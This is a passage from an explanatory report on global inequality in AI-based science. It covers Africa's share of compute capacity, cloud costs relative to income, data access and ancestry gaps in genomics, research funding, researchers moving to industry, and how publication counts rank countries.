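Articles about AI in Africa often put the continent's share of the world's computing power at less than 1%. The figure goes back at least to April 2021, when the property consultancy Knight Frank published it in *Data centres are a growing investment opportunity in Africa* (2021) and credited it to the advisory firm Xalam Analytics. It then referred to data-centre capacity of every kind, not specifically to AI chips. A *Data centres in Africa report* repeats Xalam's estimate for mid-2021 but limits it to co-location, meaning data centres whose owners rent out space for other organisations' machines.

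Xalam's managing partner, Guy Zibi, has since given figures for AI as well. *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute Capacity* (Okonji, 2026) reports his figures from an online seminar. Africa has 500 to 600 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity in operation, and accounts for under 1% of global compute and about 0.2% of AI compute. The article gives no method for any of these figures.

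Other organisations' estimates of Africa's share of world data centre capacity are similar. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, estimates 1% (500 MW), according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power*. The Africa Data Centres Association estimates 0.6% (360 MW), according to Mzekandaba (2026), *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push*. These estimates imply a world total of 50 to 60 GW. Mzekandaba's article also gives a world total of 5.5 GW, which must be wrong or refer to something narrower, because 360 MW would be 6.5% of it.

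The 1% figure is therefore plausible for data centres in general. Zibi's statement is the only source for the 0.2% figure for AI compute, though the single African host in the Oxford count is consistent with a very small share. *Africa Holds Just 0.6% Global Data Centre Capacity* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026) reports that African capacity should triple to about 1.2 GW by 2030. The association still expects the continent's share to stay about the same, because companies elsewhere are building just as fast.

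### Which computers researchers can use

Universities own little of this capacity. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell to about 15%. The fastest system in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine for science. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belongs to the AI company xAI and has 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. These shares leave out smaller clusters, because the study counted only systems that had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest system when they opened. A university cluster opening in March 2025 would have needed about 2,000 H100s to be included.

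The American share of 75% is therefore a poor measure of the computing power a biologist in Ohio can use, because much of that capacity is as closed to her as it is to a biologist in Malawi.

Academics can use two kinds of large machine, public clouds and government supercomputers. Public clouds are open to anyone who can pay, which is one reason the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* counts them. Government supercomputers typically cost academics little or nothing but mainly serve the countries that paid for them. Castro-Torres and colleagues ran their 8,800 GPU hours on the machine at their own institute in Barcelona.

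Poorer countries have few supercomputers. According to the World Bank's *Compute* (2025), a chapter of its report on digital progress, high-income countries had 86% of the 500 listed supercomputers in June 2025 and 97% of their combined speed. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1% of the speed but 15% of world economic output.

Those figures come from a list that owners join voluntarily, and many of the listed machines were not built for AI. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a 2023 OECD count in which China had 32% of the listed systems, whereas in the World Bank's figures China and India together have at most 11%. China is unlikely to have lost that many supercomputers that quickly, and its institutions have probably stopped listing them. A similar change in reporting is unlikely to explain the near absence of low-income countries.

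Public clouds and government supercomputers affect academic research most directly. Location matters more for supercomputers, because a researcher usually cannot buy time on another country's public machine, while a cloud region on another continent often works as well as one nearby.

### Renting from abroad

Anyone in Arusha with an account can rent a GPU in Virginia. Lehdonvirta and colleagues use this remote access to explain why training chips stayed concentrated: developers elsewhere could usually send their work to American regions without much loss of performance. A delay of a fraction of a second matters for a voice assistant but not for a model left training overnight. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and advises governments to weigh the costs of a national data centre, which needs affordable electricity and many local customers. Pilz and colleagues also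 point out that a system's location does not determine who uses it.

Poorer countries buy little computing power from abroad, which suggests that renting has not removed their disadvantage. The World Bank estimates that the United States sells 87% of the world's cloud exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of these American exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries about 0%.

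These sales cover all cloud services, and the World Bank reports that technology, finance and professional services have adopted the cloud most. Low-income countries may buy little because they have few firms in those industries, so the figures are not enough to prove that researchers there want GPUs and can't get them. Still, the option to rent foreign compute has not by itself led to much use of it in the poorest countries.

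### What 1,000 GPU hours cost

Computing costs about the same everywhere, so it is much more expensive relative to income in a poor country. *Bridging the new digital divide*, by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, puts the price of a GPU at 75% of annual income per head in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Income per head in Kenya is roughly $2,000, so that GPU would cost about $1,500 and must be a modest one. GSMA gives a price of up to $40,000 for Nvidia's most powerful chips, which is about 20 years of average Kenyan income.

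Researchers can rent GPUs instead of buying them. At $2 an hour, a round figure close to the €2 in EngGPT2's accounts, 1,000 GPU hours cost $2,000. That is about 13 times the computing time of the 76-hour crop-disease project and about a ninth of what Castro-Torres and colleagues used. The table compares the $2,000 with average incomes, which are rounded and show only the scale.

| Country | Income group | Approximate income per head | 1,000 GPU hours as a share of annual income | GPU hours one year's income would buy |
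|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Low | $500 | 400% | 250 |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | $2,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | $10,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| United Kingdom | High | $50,000 | 4% | 25,000 |

Rental prices vary with the chip and the provider, and a price of $4 would double every share.

Researchers seldom pay such bills out of their own income, so the size of the grant matters more. The $2,000 for 1,000 hours is less than 1% of the Lacuna Fund's grant for crop-disease data, but would be 40% of a $5,000 grant from a lecturer's own university. A team with a large foreign grant could easily pay this in any country, but the price is a serious obstacle for research that depends on local money, unless the team can get subsidised computing time.

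Even a well-funded team struggles to pay for larger computing jobs. At this price, the computing used for EngGPT2 would cost about twice the whole Lacuna grant.

The Decoder, drawing on a *New York Times* report, says that two Kenyan start-ups, Qhala and Amini, work at night because renting computing power overseas is cheaper then. It also reports that Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the University of Córdoba in Argentina, does AI research in a converted classroom with outdated chips.

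### Currency and payment

Cloud providers commonly charge in dollars or another major currency. GSMA reports that foreign exchange restrictions limit access to cloud services in Ethiopia, so a researcher there could have enough birr and still be unable to pay the bill. Buying a machine instead is also difficult, because Ethiopia taxes imported hardware heavily.

In Nigeria the problem has been devaluation. If the naira loses half its value against the dollar, the local price of a GPU hour doubles, and a team with a grant fixed in naira has to manage with half the hours or find more money. GSMA does not say how many researchers face these difficulties, so it is hard to tell how much AI-based research they prevent.

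### Connectivity

GSMA also blames poor connections, and notes that only a handful of submarine cables reach Africa. In Okonji's article, Zibi counts about 60 cables with 145 landing points, and some 700 million Africans use 4G, 5G or fibre broadband. Zibi thinks the location of computing now matters more to Africa's digital growth than further connections alone. However, a high national total does little to help a university with a slow connection.

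How much a slow internet connection matters depends on the data. Mduma and Laizer's 155,842 bean photographs would come to about 470 gigabytes if each were three megabytes. Uploading them at 10 megabits a second would take more than four days, even without interruptions. But image classifiers usually work on small pictures, and if the team first shrank each photograph to 20 kilobytes, the upload would take about 40 minutes. Genetic sequences, satellite pictures and medical scans are often harder to shrink without losing what the researcher needs. The World Bank notes that cloud providers also charge for moving large amounts of data out.

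### Rules on where data may go

A hospital team may have the money and a good connection but no legal right to send patients' scans abroad. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that some European organisations need to train large models on data that cannot leave Europe, and expected cloud companies to respond by putting more chips in Europe. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many governments now want full local control over how cloud services operate, and in some cases majority local ownership. CSIS argues that a country can have its own AI without these rules.

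More than 40 African countries have passed data-protection laws or set up authorities to oversee them, according to Mzekandaba, and some governments are beginning to require that data stay in the country. These laws often allow transfers abroad under certain conditions, so renting computing power in another country is not necessarily illegal. The restrictions are severe for teams working with health data in a country that requires the data to stay there and has no cloud region with GPUs. These teams would have to buy their own machines, at the prices GSMA describes, or do without.

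The association hopes such rules will attract data centres by guaranteeing them local customers. That could eventually help researchers, but until someone builds a data centre, the rules only leave them with fewer options.

### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese cloud companies imported some A100s before the rules took effect, but the H100 was off limits from its launch. Nvidia designed two other chips, the A800 and H800, to comply with the rules, but the US government soon restricted those too. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues found no H100s, A800s or H800s in the Chinese regions they checked. Russia and Iran, which are under Western sanctions, had no AI chips from any of the six providers.

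These controls covered chip exports, and the US government was then only considering limits on cloud rental by Chinese developers. Pilz and colleagues describe a broader US rule from early 2025 that attached conditions to chip exports to countries outside a circle of close allies. The government announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule. Price and access to foreign currency are probably bigger obstacles than export controls for most low-income countries, which buy few advanced chips.

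Controls on renting computing power would reach much further. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48% of them, measured by investment value. The US government could regulate those sites through the companies that run them, so a change in American policy might cut a researcher off from a GPU in Johannesburg as easily as from one in Virginia.

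## Who holds the data, the research money and the skilled staff

A team with money can rent computing power from abroad, but data, grants and experienced colleagues are harder to get at short notice. A country that lacks them gains little from cheap computing.

### Data that cost money or belong to someone else

AI models often fail outside the setting they were trained in, so researchers in poor countries need data about their own patients, soils or languages, and often comparison data from elsewhere. Some of this data costs money, foreign institutions control some of it, and much of it does not exist.

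UK Biobank holds health records, scans and genetic data from half a million British volunteers, and many medical studies that use AI depend on it. It has charged approved researchers between £3,000 and £9,000 for three years' access, depending on the types of data they want, with a lower fee for applicants from poorer countries. Researchers generally have to analyse the data on UK Biobank's cloud platform and pay for the computing. The lowest standard fee would take most of a $5,000 local grant. Teams that qualify for the discount avoid much of that expense, but they still have to pay for computing unless they obtain free credits.

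Journal articles are also data for researchers who use language models to extract results from thousands of papers. Elsevier, one of the largest journal publishers, lets researchers at subscribing universities process its articles by computer for non-commercial purposes. Researchers at a university that cannot afford the subscription get neither this right nor access to read the articles. Open-access articles and cheap subscriptions for poor countries narrow the gap.

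Universities cannot buy some data at all. *The AI Talent Equation*, a SwissCore article on Europe's trouble in keeping AI researchers, lists proprietary datasets among the things that draw them to companies. In the United Nations University's *The Algorithm Divide* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that data produce models, models produce revenue, and revenue pays for more data and computing, so leading countries move further ahead. He does not measure this cycle. The argument is plausible for companies, whose private data grow with their customers, but it applies less well to public research, where a team that publishes its data also helps its rivals.

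Data about poor countries are often under foreign control. The Demographic and Health Surveys have collected information on births, illness and living conditions in about 90 countries, most of them poor. Researchers who train models to estimate poverty from satellite images often rely on these surveys for the correct answers. An American contractor ran the programme, mostly with money from the US government's aid agency. When the government froze foreign aid in early 2025, the programme stopped handling new requests for data, including requests from the countries surveyed.

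Samples can also cause disputes. In 2019 Stellenbosch University in South Africa asked the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain to return DNA samples, after allegations that the institute had planned to sell a gene chip based on African DNA without proper agreements. The institute denied misusing the samples.

### Genomics, where the gaps are best measured

Geneticists have counted who takes part in their studies and tested how well the results apply to everyone else, which makes their field the clearest example of what missing data do. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) compares the DNA of many thousands of people at a very large number of points. It looks for variants that are more common in people with a particular disease or trait. Most variants have tiny effects, so researchers add them up in a polygenic score:

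score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the weight the study gives that variant. The score is much simpler than a neural network, but its weights also come from examples, and it works less well for people who differ from those examples.

People of European ancestry made up 90.53% of all participants in genome-wide association studies (GWAS) in mid-2025 (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026, *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*). In July 2021, Inside Precision Medicine's *Precision through diversity* reported that participants were 88.6% European, about 7% Asian, 0.9% Hispanic or Latin American, 0.87% African-American or Afro-Caribbean, and 0.35% African.

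These percentages are inexact. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science at Oxford, which monitors GWAS diversity, put the European share at 89.31% in March 2020 and 95.67% in a later update. The monitor can count the same person many times, once for each study that uses their genome, and thousands of publications have drawn on UK Biobank. A change of a few points may therefore only reflect researchers reusing one large British dataset more often. People of African ancestry are a very small minority in all the counts.

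High-income countries have about 17% of the world's population but supplied 84% of participants in genome-wide association studies, according to *Monitoring diversity in genome-wide association studies* (2026). That is about 25 times as many participants per capita as the rest of the world supplied.

Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, tested polygenic scores based on people of European ancestry on participants in UK Biobank and a survey of older Americans, covering 54 traits. On average, the scores explained about half as much of the variation in a trait among people of South Asian ancestry as among Europeans, a third as much among people of East Asian ancestry and a quarter as much among people of African ancestry. The loss varied greatly by trait. In UK Biobank, scores for cognition and education kept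 only 12% of their accuracy in the African-ancestry group.

Part of the loss comes from how people inherit DNA. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together in blocks, so a GWAS often picks up a harmless variant that sits near the one with the effect. These blocks are shorter in African populations, so the harmless variant is a less reliable marker there.

Variants also differ in frequency between populations. A variant with frequency p and effect size β accounts for 2p(1 − p)β² of the variation between people. If its frequency is 40% in Europe and 5% elsewhere, it contributes 0.48β² in Europe but only 0.095β² elsewhere, about a fifth as much, even if its biological effect is identical. The European study also cannot detect variants that are absent in Europe.

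Alemu and colleagues estimate that differences in which genetic variants are inherited together, and in how common those variants are, explain 82% of the accuracy that genetic scores lose in people of African ancestry, but only 34% in people of East Asian ancestry and 25% in people of South Asian ancestry. Differences in environment, or in how strongly genes affect a trait, may explain much of the rest. All the participants lived in Britain or the United States, so the scores could be more or less accurate for people in Lagos or Dhaka.

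The gaps affect medical care. Pomales-Matos and colleagues describe a 2024 study of polygenic scores for heart disease. Given one person with the disease and one without, the scores would identify the person with the disease about 77% of the time for white Europeans and 66% for people of African ancestry, compared with 50% for guessing. In another study, genetic tests for inherited heart-muscle disease found a likely cause in 29% of white patients and 18% of patients from under-represented minorities. The results were inconclusive for 25% and 40% respectively.

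Statistical methods that combine data from several ancestries can recover some of the accuracy, but they still need data from each one. For one smoking trait, *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* used European samples about 22 times as large as the African-ancestry ones. Convenience adds to the imbalance, and *Multi-omics approaches for understanding gene-environment interactions in noncommunicable diseases* (2025) criticises researchers' heavy reliance on easily accessible collections such as UK Biobank.

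Local data can also lead to discoveries that European data would not allow. Navoly, in *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics*, cites a study of more than 260,000 Japanese people that found a variant linked to weaker heart function, which a study of Europeans alone would have missed. African populations have the greatest genetic diversity in the world, and their shorter inherited blocks of DNA make it easier to identify which variant has the effect. An African university with its own large collection would have an advantage that others could not gain by downloading data. However, the Japanese finding came from a very large study in a rich country.

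Another way to include more people is to recruit them in rich countries. The American *All of Us* programme deliberately enrols a diverse population and now has 633,540 participants, 414,828 of them with whole-genome data, according to *Shared trans-ancestry architecture of HLA-mediated disease risk* (2026). Its data should make predictions fairer for African Americans, and perhaps for Africans. But even as datasets become more diverse, laboratories in the same countries can still do the analysis and publish the papers.

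### Research money

Research budgets differ more between countries than incomes do, because rich countries also spend a larger share of their income on research. UNESCO put research and development spending in 2018 at 1.79% of economic output worldwide and about 0.5% in sub-Saharan Africa. Four in five countries spent less than 1%, and the G20 group of large economies accounted for about nine-tenths of world research spending.

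Suppose that a country with $50,000 of income per head spends 2.5% of it on research, and one with $500 per head spends 0.5%. The rich country spends $1,250 per person and the poor one $2.50, a ratio of 500 to 1. Most of the gap comes from income, so the poor country could raise its research share to the rich country's level and still spend only a hundredth as much per person. Local salaries and fieldwork cost less in the poor country, but imported equipment and foreign software licences do not.

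Draux's *Research on artificial intelligence* counts AI grants in Dimensions, a database of publications and publicly recorded research funding. The definition of AI includes fields that depend heavily on computing, such as bioinformatics and theoretical chemistry.

| Country of funder | AI grants, 2012 | AI grants, 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,210 | 11,467 | +12% |
| China | 4,267 | 7,345 | +72% |
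| Japan | 3,755 | 6,465 | +72% |

Brazil ranked seventh throughout, with more than 1,200 grants a year. According to Draux, most of Africa, South America and Asia together accounted for under 5% of the total. Worldwide, AI grants grew by 58.3% and grants in all fields by 55.8%, so AI's share of research grants barely changed.

Counting grants gives a $5,000 award the same weight as a $5 million one, so it probably understates the funding gap. The database may also miss small grants from universities and ministries in poor countries, which would make those countries look less active than they are. The figures stop in 2020, before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

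Governments in rich countries and China have since started large programmes for AI in science. In October 2025 the European Commission set aside €600 million for scientists' access to computing power, and said it aimed to double the yearly AI spending of its main research programme to more than €3 billion. In December 2025 the US Department of Energy announced over $320 million for the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data for AI-based research. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 listed science and technology first among its fields but gave no overall budget.

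The €600 million in European funding for computing would buy 300 million GPU hours at €2 an hour, enough for about 34,000 jobs the size of Castro-Torres and colleagues' study. The funding is also more than 2,000 times the Lacuna Fund's grant for African crop-disease data.

Foreign donors fund some of what poor countries' own budgets do not. TechCabal's *Africa holds just 1% of global AI talent* (2025) mentions German, Canadian, British and Swedish aid for AI in Africa, an additional $9 million from Google for research at African universities, and a Japanese training programme. An official at Japan's aid agency told TechCabal that donors had been working separately, without fully knowing what the others were doing. Donor money can pay for a dataset or a course, but a permanent university research group needs a budget that lasts beyond the project.

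### Where AI researchers train and work

A research group needs someone who will notice when a model's test set overlaps with its training set, and its students need supervisors who have run machine learning projects.

The best-known figures on AI researchers concern the elite. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced the careers of people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In its 2022 data, 47% of the top group had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, while 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites MacroPolo's estimate that 42% of top-tier researchers, coincidentally the same percentage, had moved abroad.

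China keeps more of its graduates than it used to. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes the American lead in attracting top researchers as marginal and fragile, and notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its models with staff trained in China, many of whom had never studied or worked abroad. The flow of talent to America can therefore weaken, at least from a country with China's money and universities.

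In *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2026) used LinkedIn's advertising data to see where graduates of 1,504 ranked universities in 102 countries had gone. Of those who had moved abroad, 38.4% were in the United States, 7.9% in the United Kingdom, 6.8% in Canada and 5.2% in the United Arab Emirates. The figures cover every field but only people with LinkedIn accounts. They suggest that migration in AI follows an older pattern that would exist without AI.

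*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports that Nigeria and South Africa have many universities with postgraduate programmes in AI, but that few professors who focus on the subject remain on the continent. Many technically trained people also choose software development or telecommunications, which pay sooner. TechCabal puts Africa's share of the world's AI talent at 1% but does not explain how it got that figure. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so even a share several times as large would still be low relative to its population.

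Japan plans to train 30,000 Africans for AI work over three years. TechCabal warns that without local companies and laboratories to employ them, Africa could end up training staff for foreign employers. People who emigrate sometimes collaborate with former colleagues or come back, which offsets part of the loss, but they do not usually teach the next class of students.

The number of elite AI researchers is also an imperfect guide to who can do AI-based research. The team in Arusha needed someone who could adapt an existing neural network to bean leaves, and far more people can do that than can publish at NeurIPS.

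### Companies and universities

Even rich universities struggle to keep AI researchers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and pay for 42,000 AI researchers. The proportion working outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The paper calls this group "industry", but it covers every employer that is not a university or college, so it probably includes some government laboratories and hospitals.

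Between 2001 and 2021, the inflation-adjusted annual earnings of the best-paid 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while those of the best-paid 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million. After moving permanently from a university to industry, people published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained over six times as many patents. Their earnings rose 63% compared with those of similar people who changed jobs within academia.

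Companies also recruit internationally. The US-born share of AI researchers in American industry fell by 5.5 percentage points, and researchers from China and India account for almost all of the change. Akcigit and colleagues did not study the effect on the countries of origin. If American universities fill vacancies from abroad, the pay gap in the United States could also draw staff from universities in poorer countries, but nobody has measured whether this happens.

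In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) used publications to track researchers moving between universities and companies. They found a growing net flow to companies, particularly Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers who moved to industry were at first cited more than comparable ones who stayed in universities, but the advantage faded the longer they worked in industry.

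The later version, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), uses the OpenAlex database and finds that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions are the most likely to leave. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) gives the scale as 1.7 million AI papers by 143,000 researchers between 2000 and 2021. After the move, their work was less cited, less novel and less disruptive. (A paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on.)

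*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, reports that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to join a company in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. This ratio compares two extremes and comes from a statistical model, so it does not mean that most of these younger researchers leave. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) cites a study of five top research institutions, which found that a quarter of their AI researchers moved to industry.

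Researchers who join a company and stop publishing disappear from publication data, so the findings on novelty and citations describe only people who still publish. Akcigit and colleagues avoid this problem by using job records, which continue whether or not a person writes papers. Neither research team compared countries, and a researcher who moves from Stanford to Google stays in the same country.

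*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer scientists to compare people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it did not. One accepted paper raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by two to six percentage points. The researchers estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year because of these moves. For a university in a poor country, this means that a young researcher's first success may also lead to a job offer elsewhere.

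Universities can offer researchers the freedom to publish, but this is far from enough to offset the pay gap at the top of the market. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that companies can hire researchers for about 20% less if they let them publish, while Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

### The engineers who keep the computers running

Few of these studies cover the people who run research computing. A shared cluster needs staff to install software, divide computing time among users, replace failed parts, keep intruders out and help researchers whose programs crash.

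Engineers cost more than computing in most small projects. A salary of $30,000 a year would buy 15,000 GPU hours at $2 each, almost 200 times what the 76-hour crop-disease project used. Local pay may be much lower in a poor country, which is an advantage as long as projects can keep their engineers. But banks, telecommunications firms and cloud companies want their skills, and some engineers can work for foreign employers without leaving home. Short grants make it harder to keep them, since a two-year project cannot offer a permanent post.

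### Which input is hardest to buy quickly

A university in a low-income country that received a large grant could rent GPUs the same day and buy licences to existing datasets within weeks or months. Collecting new data would take longer. The photographs of beans and potatoes took between three months and a year to collect, and a genetic collection the size of Japan's would take many years.

Experienced staff are probably the hardest resource for most projects to obtain. A doctorate takes about four years, and becoming a supervisor takes several more. To hire people who are already trained, a university would have to compete with foreign universities and companies, and the evidence on pay shows that even American universities often lose that competition. Creating new data also requires experienced staff to design the collection and check the labels.

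The evidence for this ranking is indirect, since nobody has given comparable universities the same money and timed how long each input took to arrive. There is also evidence against it. Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, Bosun Tijani, said in an interview that his country had the talent but lacked the computing infrastructure. TechCabal reports that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs for complex research. For those who lack it, GPU hours would be the quickest help and may also give some of them a reason to stay.

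## What publication records show about AI use by country

A country short of computing power, data or staff should publish less AI-based research than it would if it had more of them. Researchers can't observe how much it would have published, but they can count existing papers and compare countries. A country can rank near the top or the bottom depending on which papers researchers count, how they assign papers to countries and what they divide the totals by.

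### Finding AI in 227 million abstracts

Castro-Torres and colleagues made the widest count so far, starting from about 266 million records in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works. They kept articles, books, book chapters, dissertations and preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from 1960 to 2024 and dropped records with abstracts under 200 characters, which left 227,854,643 works.

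Earlier studies had mostly searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "machine learning". Such a search finds papers that use neural networks, but also papers that only discuss their dangers. To separate the two, the team had a language model copy out the sentences in each abstract that described the study's methods. The model then received only those sentences, listed the methods and marked whether any was AI. This makes it less likely to count a paper as using AI because the abstract mentions an AI term in passing.

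Five people then checked a sample of 911 abstracts, with three reading each one. They settled disagreements among themselves and then with the model, and the final labels were used as the correct answers. Of the papers the model labelled as using AI, 86% did, and it found 98% of the papers that used AI. Its typical mistakes included reviews that discuss AI without using it, and abstracts in which "AI" stood for something else, such as autoinducer, a signalling molecule in bacteria.

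The 98% is probably too high for the whole collection. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of works that the model labelled as using AI, using other methods and using no method, whereas only a few percent of all works use AI. If the model overlooked AI in 1% of the abstracts it labelled as free of AI, it would miss about six papers in the sample but more than two million across the collection. Castro-Torres and colleagues also report that misses outnumbered false alarms by more than seven to one in the sample, and take this as a sign that they have not overestimated AI use. Their accuracy figures imply the opposite ratio, so the two labels are probably swapped.

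AI use grew exponentially after about 2015 in all four broad domains of science. By 2024, AI-based works made up 10.7% of works that reported any method in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities.

### Two maps that disagree

To compare countries, Castro-Torres and colleagues assigned each work to the country where its first author worked. They included countries with at least a million people and at least 100 publications between 2002 and 2024, which gave them 77.5 million works to map.

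Rich countries lead on the map of AI adoption rates, while the belt from Indonesia to Algeria leads on the map of AI prevalence. Poland, China, Saudi Arabia and Iran also have high adoption rates. In the physical sciences and engineering, high rates extend to almost every region except sub-Saharan Africa, and the team calls the low rates there the main evidence of persistent inequality. India and its neighbours have high prevalence but do not rank high on adoption.

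Two imaginary countries show how both maps can be right:

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 10 million |
| All papers | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| AI-based papers | 100 | 2,500 |
| AI prevalence | 10% | 5% |
| AI adoption rate (AI-based papers per 100,000 inhabitants) | 0.1 | 25 |

Researchers in X use AI in twice as large a share of their papers as researchers in Y, but Y produces 250 times as many AI-based papers per inhabitant. This is because Y publishes 500 papers of all kinds per 100,000 inhabitants and X publishes one. X's higher rate of AI use halves the gap, from 500-fold for all research to 250-fold for AI-based research. Even if every paper in X used AI, X would produce only one AI-based paper per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 25 in Y. A country in X's position can catch up only by publishing more research.

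Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that AI use is prevalent in research from some southern countries because these countries are concentrating their resources on AI, while northern research uses a wider range of methods, perhaps because the North produces so much research.

Differences in the mix of fields could produce the same pattern even if researchers in every country took up AI equally readily. Suppose researchers everywhere used AI at the 2024 rate for their domain. A country with 60% of its papers in the physical sciences and engineering, 20% in health, 10% in the life sciences and 10% in the social sciences and humanities would have a prevalence of 7.9%. A country with 25%, 30%, 20% and 25% of its papers in those fields, respectively, would have a prevalence of 5.4%. Many countries in the belt publish a lot of engineering, so part of their lead may reflect their mix of fields.

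### The life sciences up to 2022

An earlier study looked at the life sciences alone in more detail. In *The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research*, Schmallenbach, Bärnighausen and Lerchenmueller (2024) searched titles and abstracts for 214 AI-related terms and found 397,967 publications from 2000 to 2022. Most came from PubMed, the standard index of biomedical papers, and the rest from computer science conferences. Because this was a word search, the total includes some papers that discuss AI without using it. The team assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually leads the laboratory in these fields.

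Asia produced the most papers, over half of them from China. China overtook the United States in yearly output in 2020, but the United States still led over the whole period. Together they produced about 44% of the world's papers. The table also gives rates per inhabitant, calculated with rounded 2022 populations.

| Country | AI papers in life science, 2000–2022 | Papers per 100,000 inhabitants |
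|---|---|---|
| United States | 101,195 | 30 |
| China | 73,129 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 21,215 | 31 |
| Germany | 18,759 | 22 |
| Japan | 15,263 | 12 |
| Canada | 12,578 | 32 |
| India | 12,560 | 0.9 |
| South Korea | 12,264 | 24 |

Canada and India published almost the same number of papers, but Canada published about 36 times as many per inhabitant.

Schmallenbach and colleagues also compared how often the papers appeared in high-ranking outlets, which they defined as the top three journals in each category and conferences with the highest grade in a standard ranking. About 10% of the papers from North America, Europe and Oceania appeared in such outlets, compared with about 5% of those from Asia, Latin America and Africa. In recent years Asia's share has been rising and Europe's has been falling.

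Citations followed a similar pattern. Compared with papers from Asia, papers from North America received 40% more citations from other life science papers, Oceania 26% more, Europe 20% more and Africa 10% more, while Latin America received fewer. When the team compared only papers in the same journal or conference, most of these differences disappeared, but those for Africa and Latin America remained. The team concludes that research quality explains the citation gaps, rather than scientists favouring work from particular regions.

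That conclusion depends on treating a journal's rank as a measure of quality. If editors reject good papers from Nairobi or Lima more often than equally good ones from Boston, a comparison within journals cannot detect that bias. Schmallenbach and colleagues acknowledge that access to journals may differ, for instance because some researchers are not comfortable writing in English.

Africa and Latin America together produced less than 5% of the papers, but by the same study's figures they have more than a quarter of the world's people and over half of its burden of disease. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* also puts Africa's share of all AI research output below 5%. Most of Africa's output comes from Tunisia, Egypt, Algeria, Morocco and South Africa, with contributions from Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya. The continental figure doesn't show the gap between these countries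 and the rest of Africa.

### Joint papers

Researchers who lack GPUs, data or engineers at home may be able to get them by collaborating with a partner abroad. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that life science papers with authors in more than one country received 21% more citations than single-country papers, after adjusting for the lead author's country, team size and year. The international papers also appeared in high-ranking outlets 35% more often. Strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, so it is unclear from this comparison how much collaboration itself helped.

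African lead authors worked with someone abroad on 36% of their papers, compared with 16% for Asian and 18% for North American lead authors. Kenya's rate was over 40%, and two-thirds of its papers in high-ranking outlets had foreign co-authors. According to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, African researchers are much more likely to write with Europeans or Asians, whose institutions often provide the funding, than with colleagues in neighbouring countries.

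Worldwide, however, international collaboration has not become more common. Papers with authors from more than one country stayed below 20% of AI research in the life sciences. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that the countries with the most AI papers mostly write together and build on each other's work less than before. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are moving away from the United States in AI research as China becomes more central. Researchers in countries with small research systems may increasingly have to choose between American and Chinese partners, although the study covers the large producers and not the smallest ones.

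How a study counts joint papers affects how it ranks countries. Suppose the first two of a paper's five authors work in Kenya and the other three, including the last, work in Britain. Castro-Torres and colleagues would count the paper as Kenyan, and Schmallenbach and colleagues as British. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications on artificial intelligence per million people* (2026) would count it once for each country. A study that divides credit among authors would give Kenya 0.4 of a paper and Britain 0.6. The choice of method could change Kenya's total a great deal, though it hardly matters for a country with few joint papers.

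### Better careers, narrower topics

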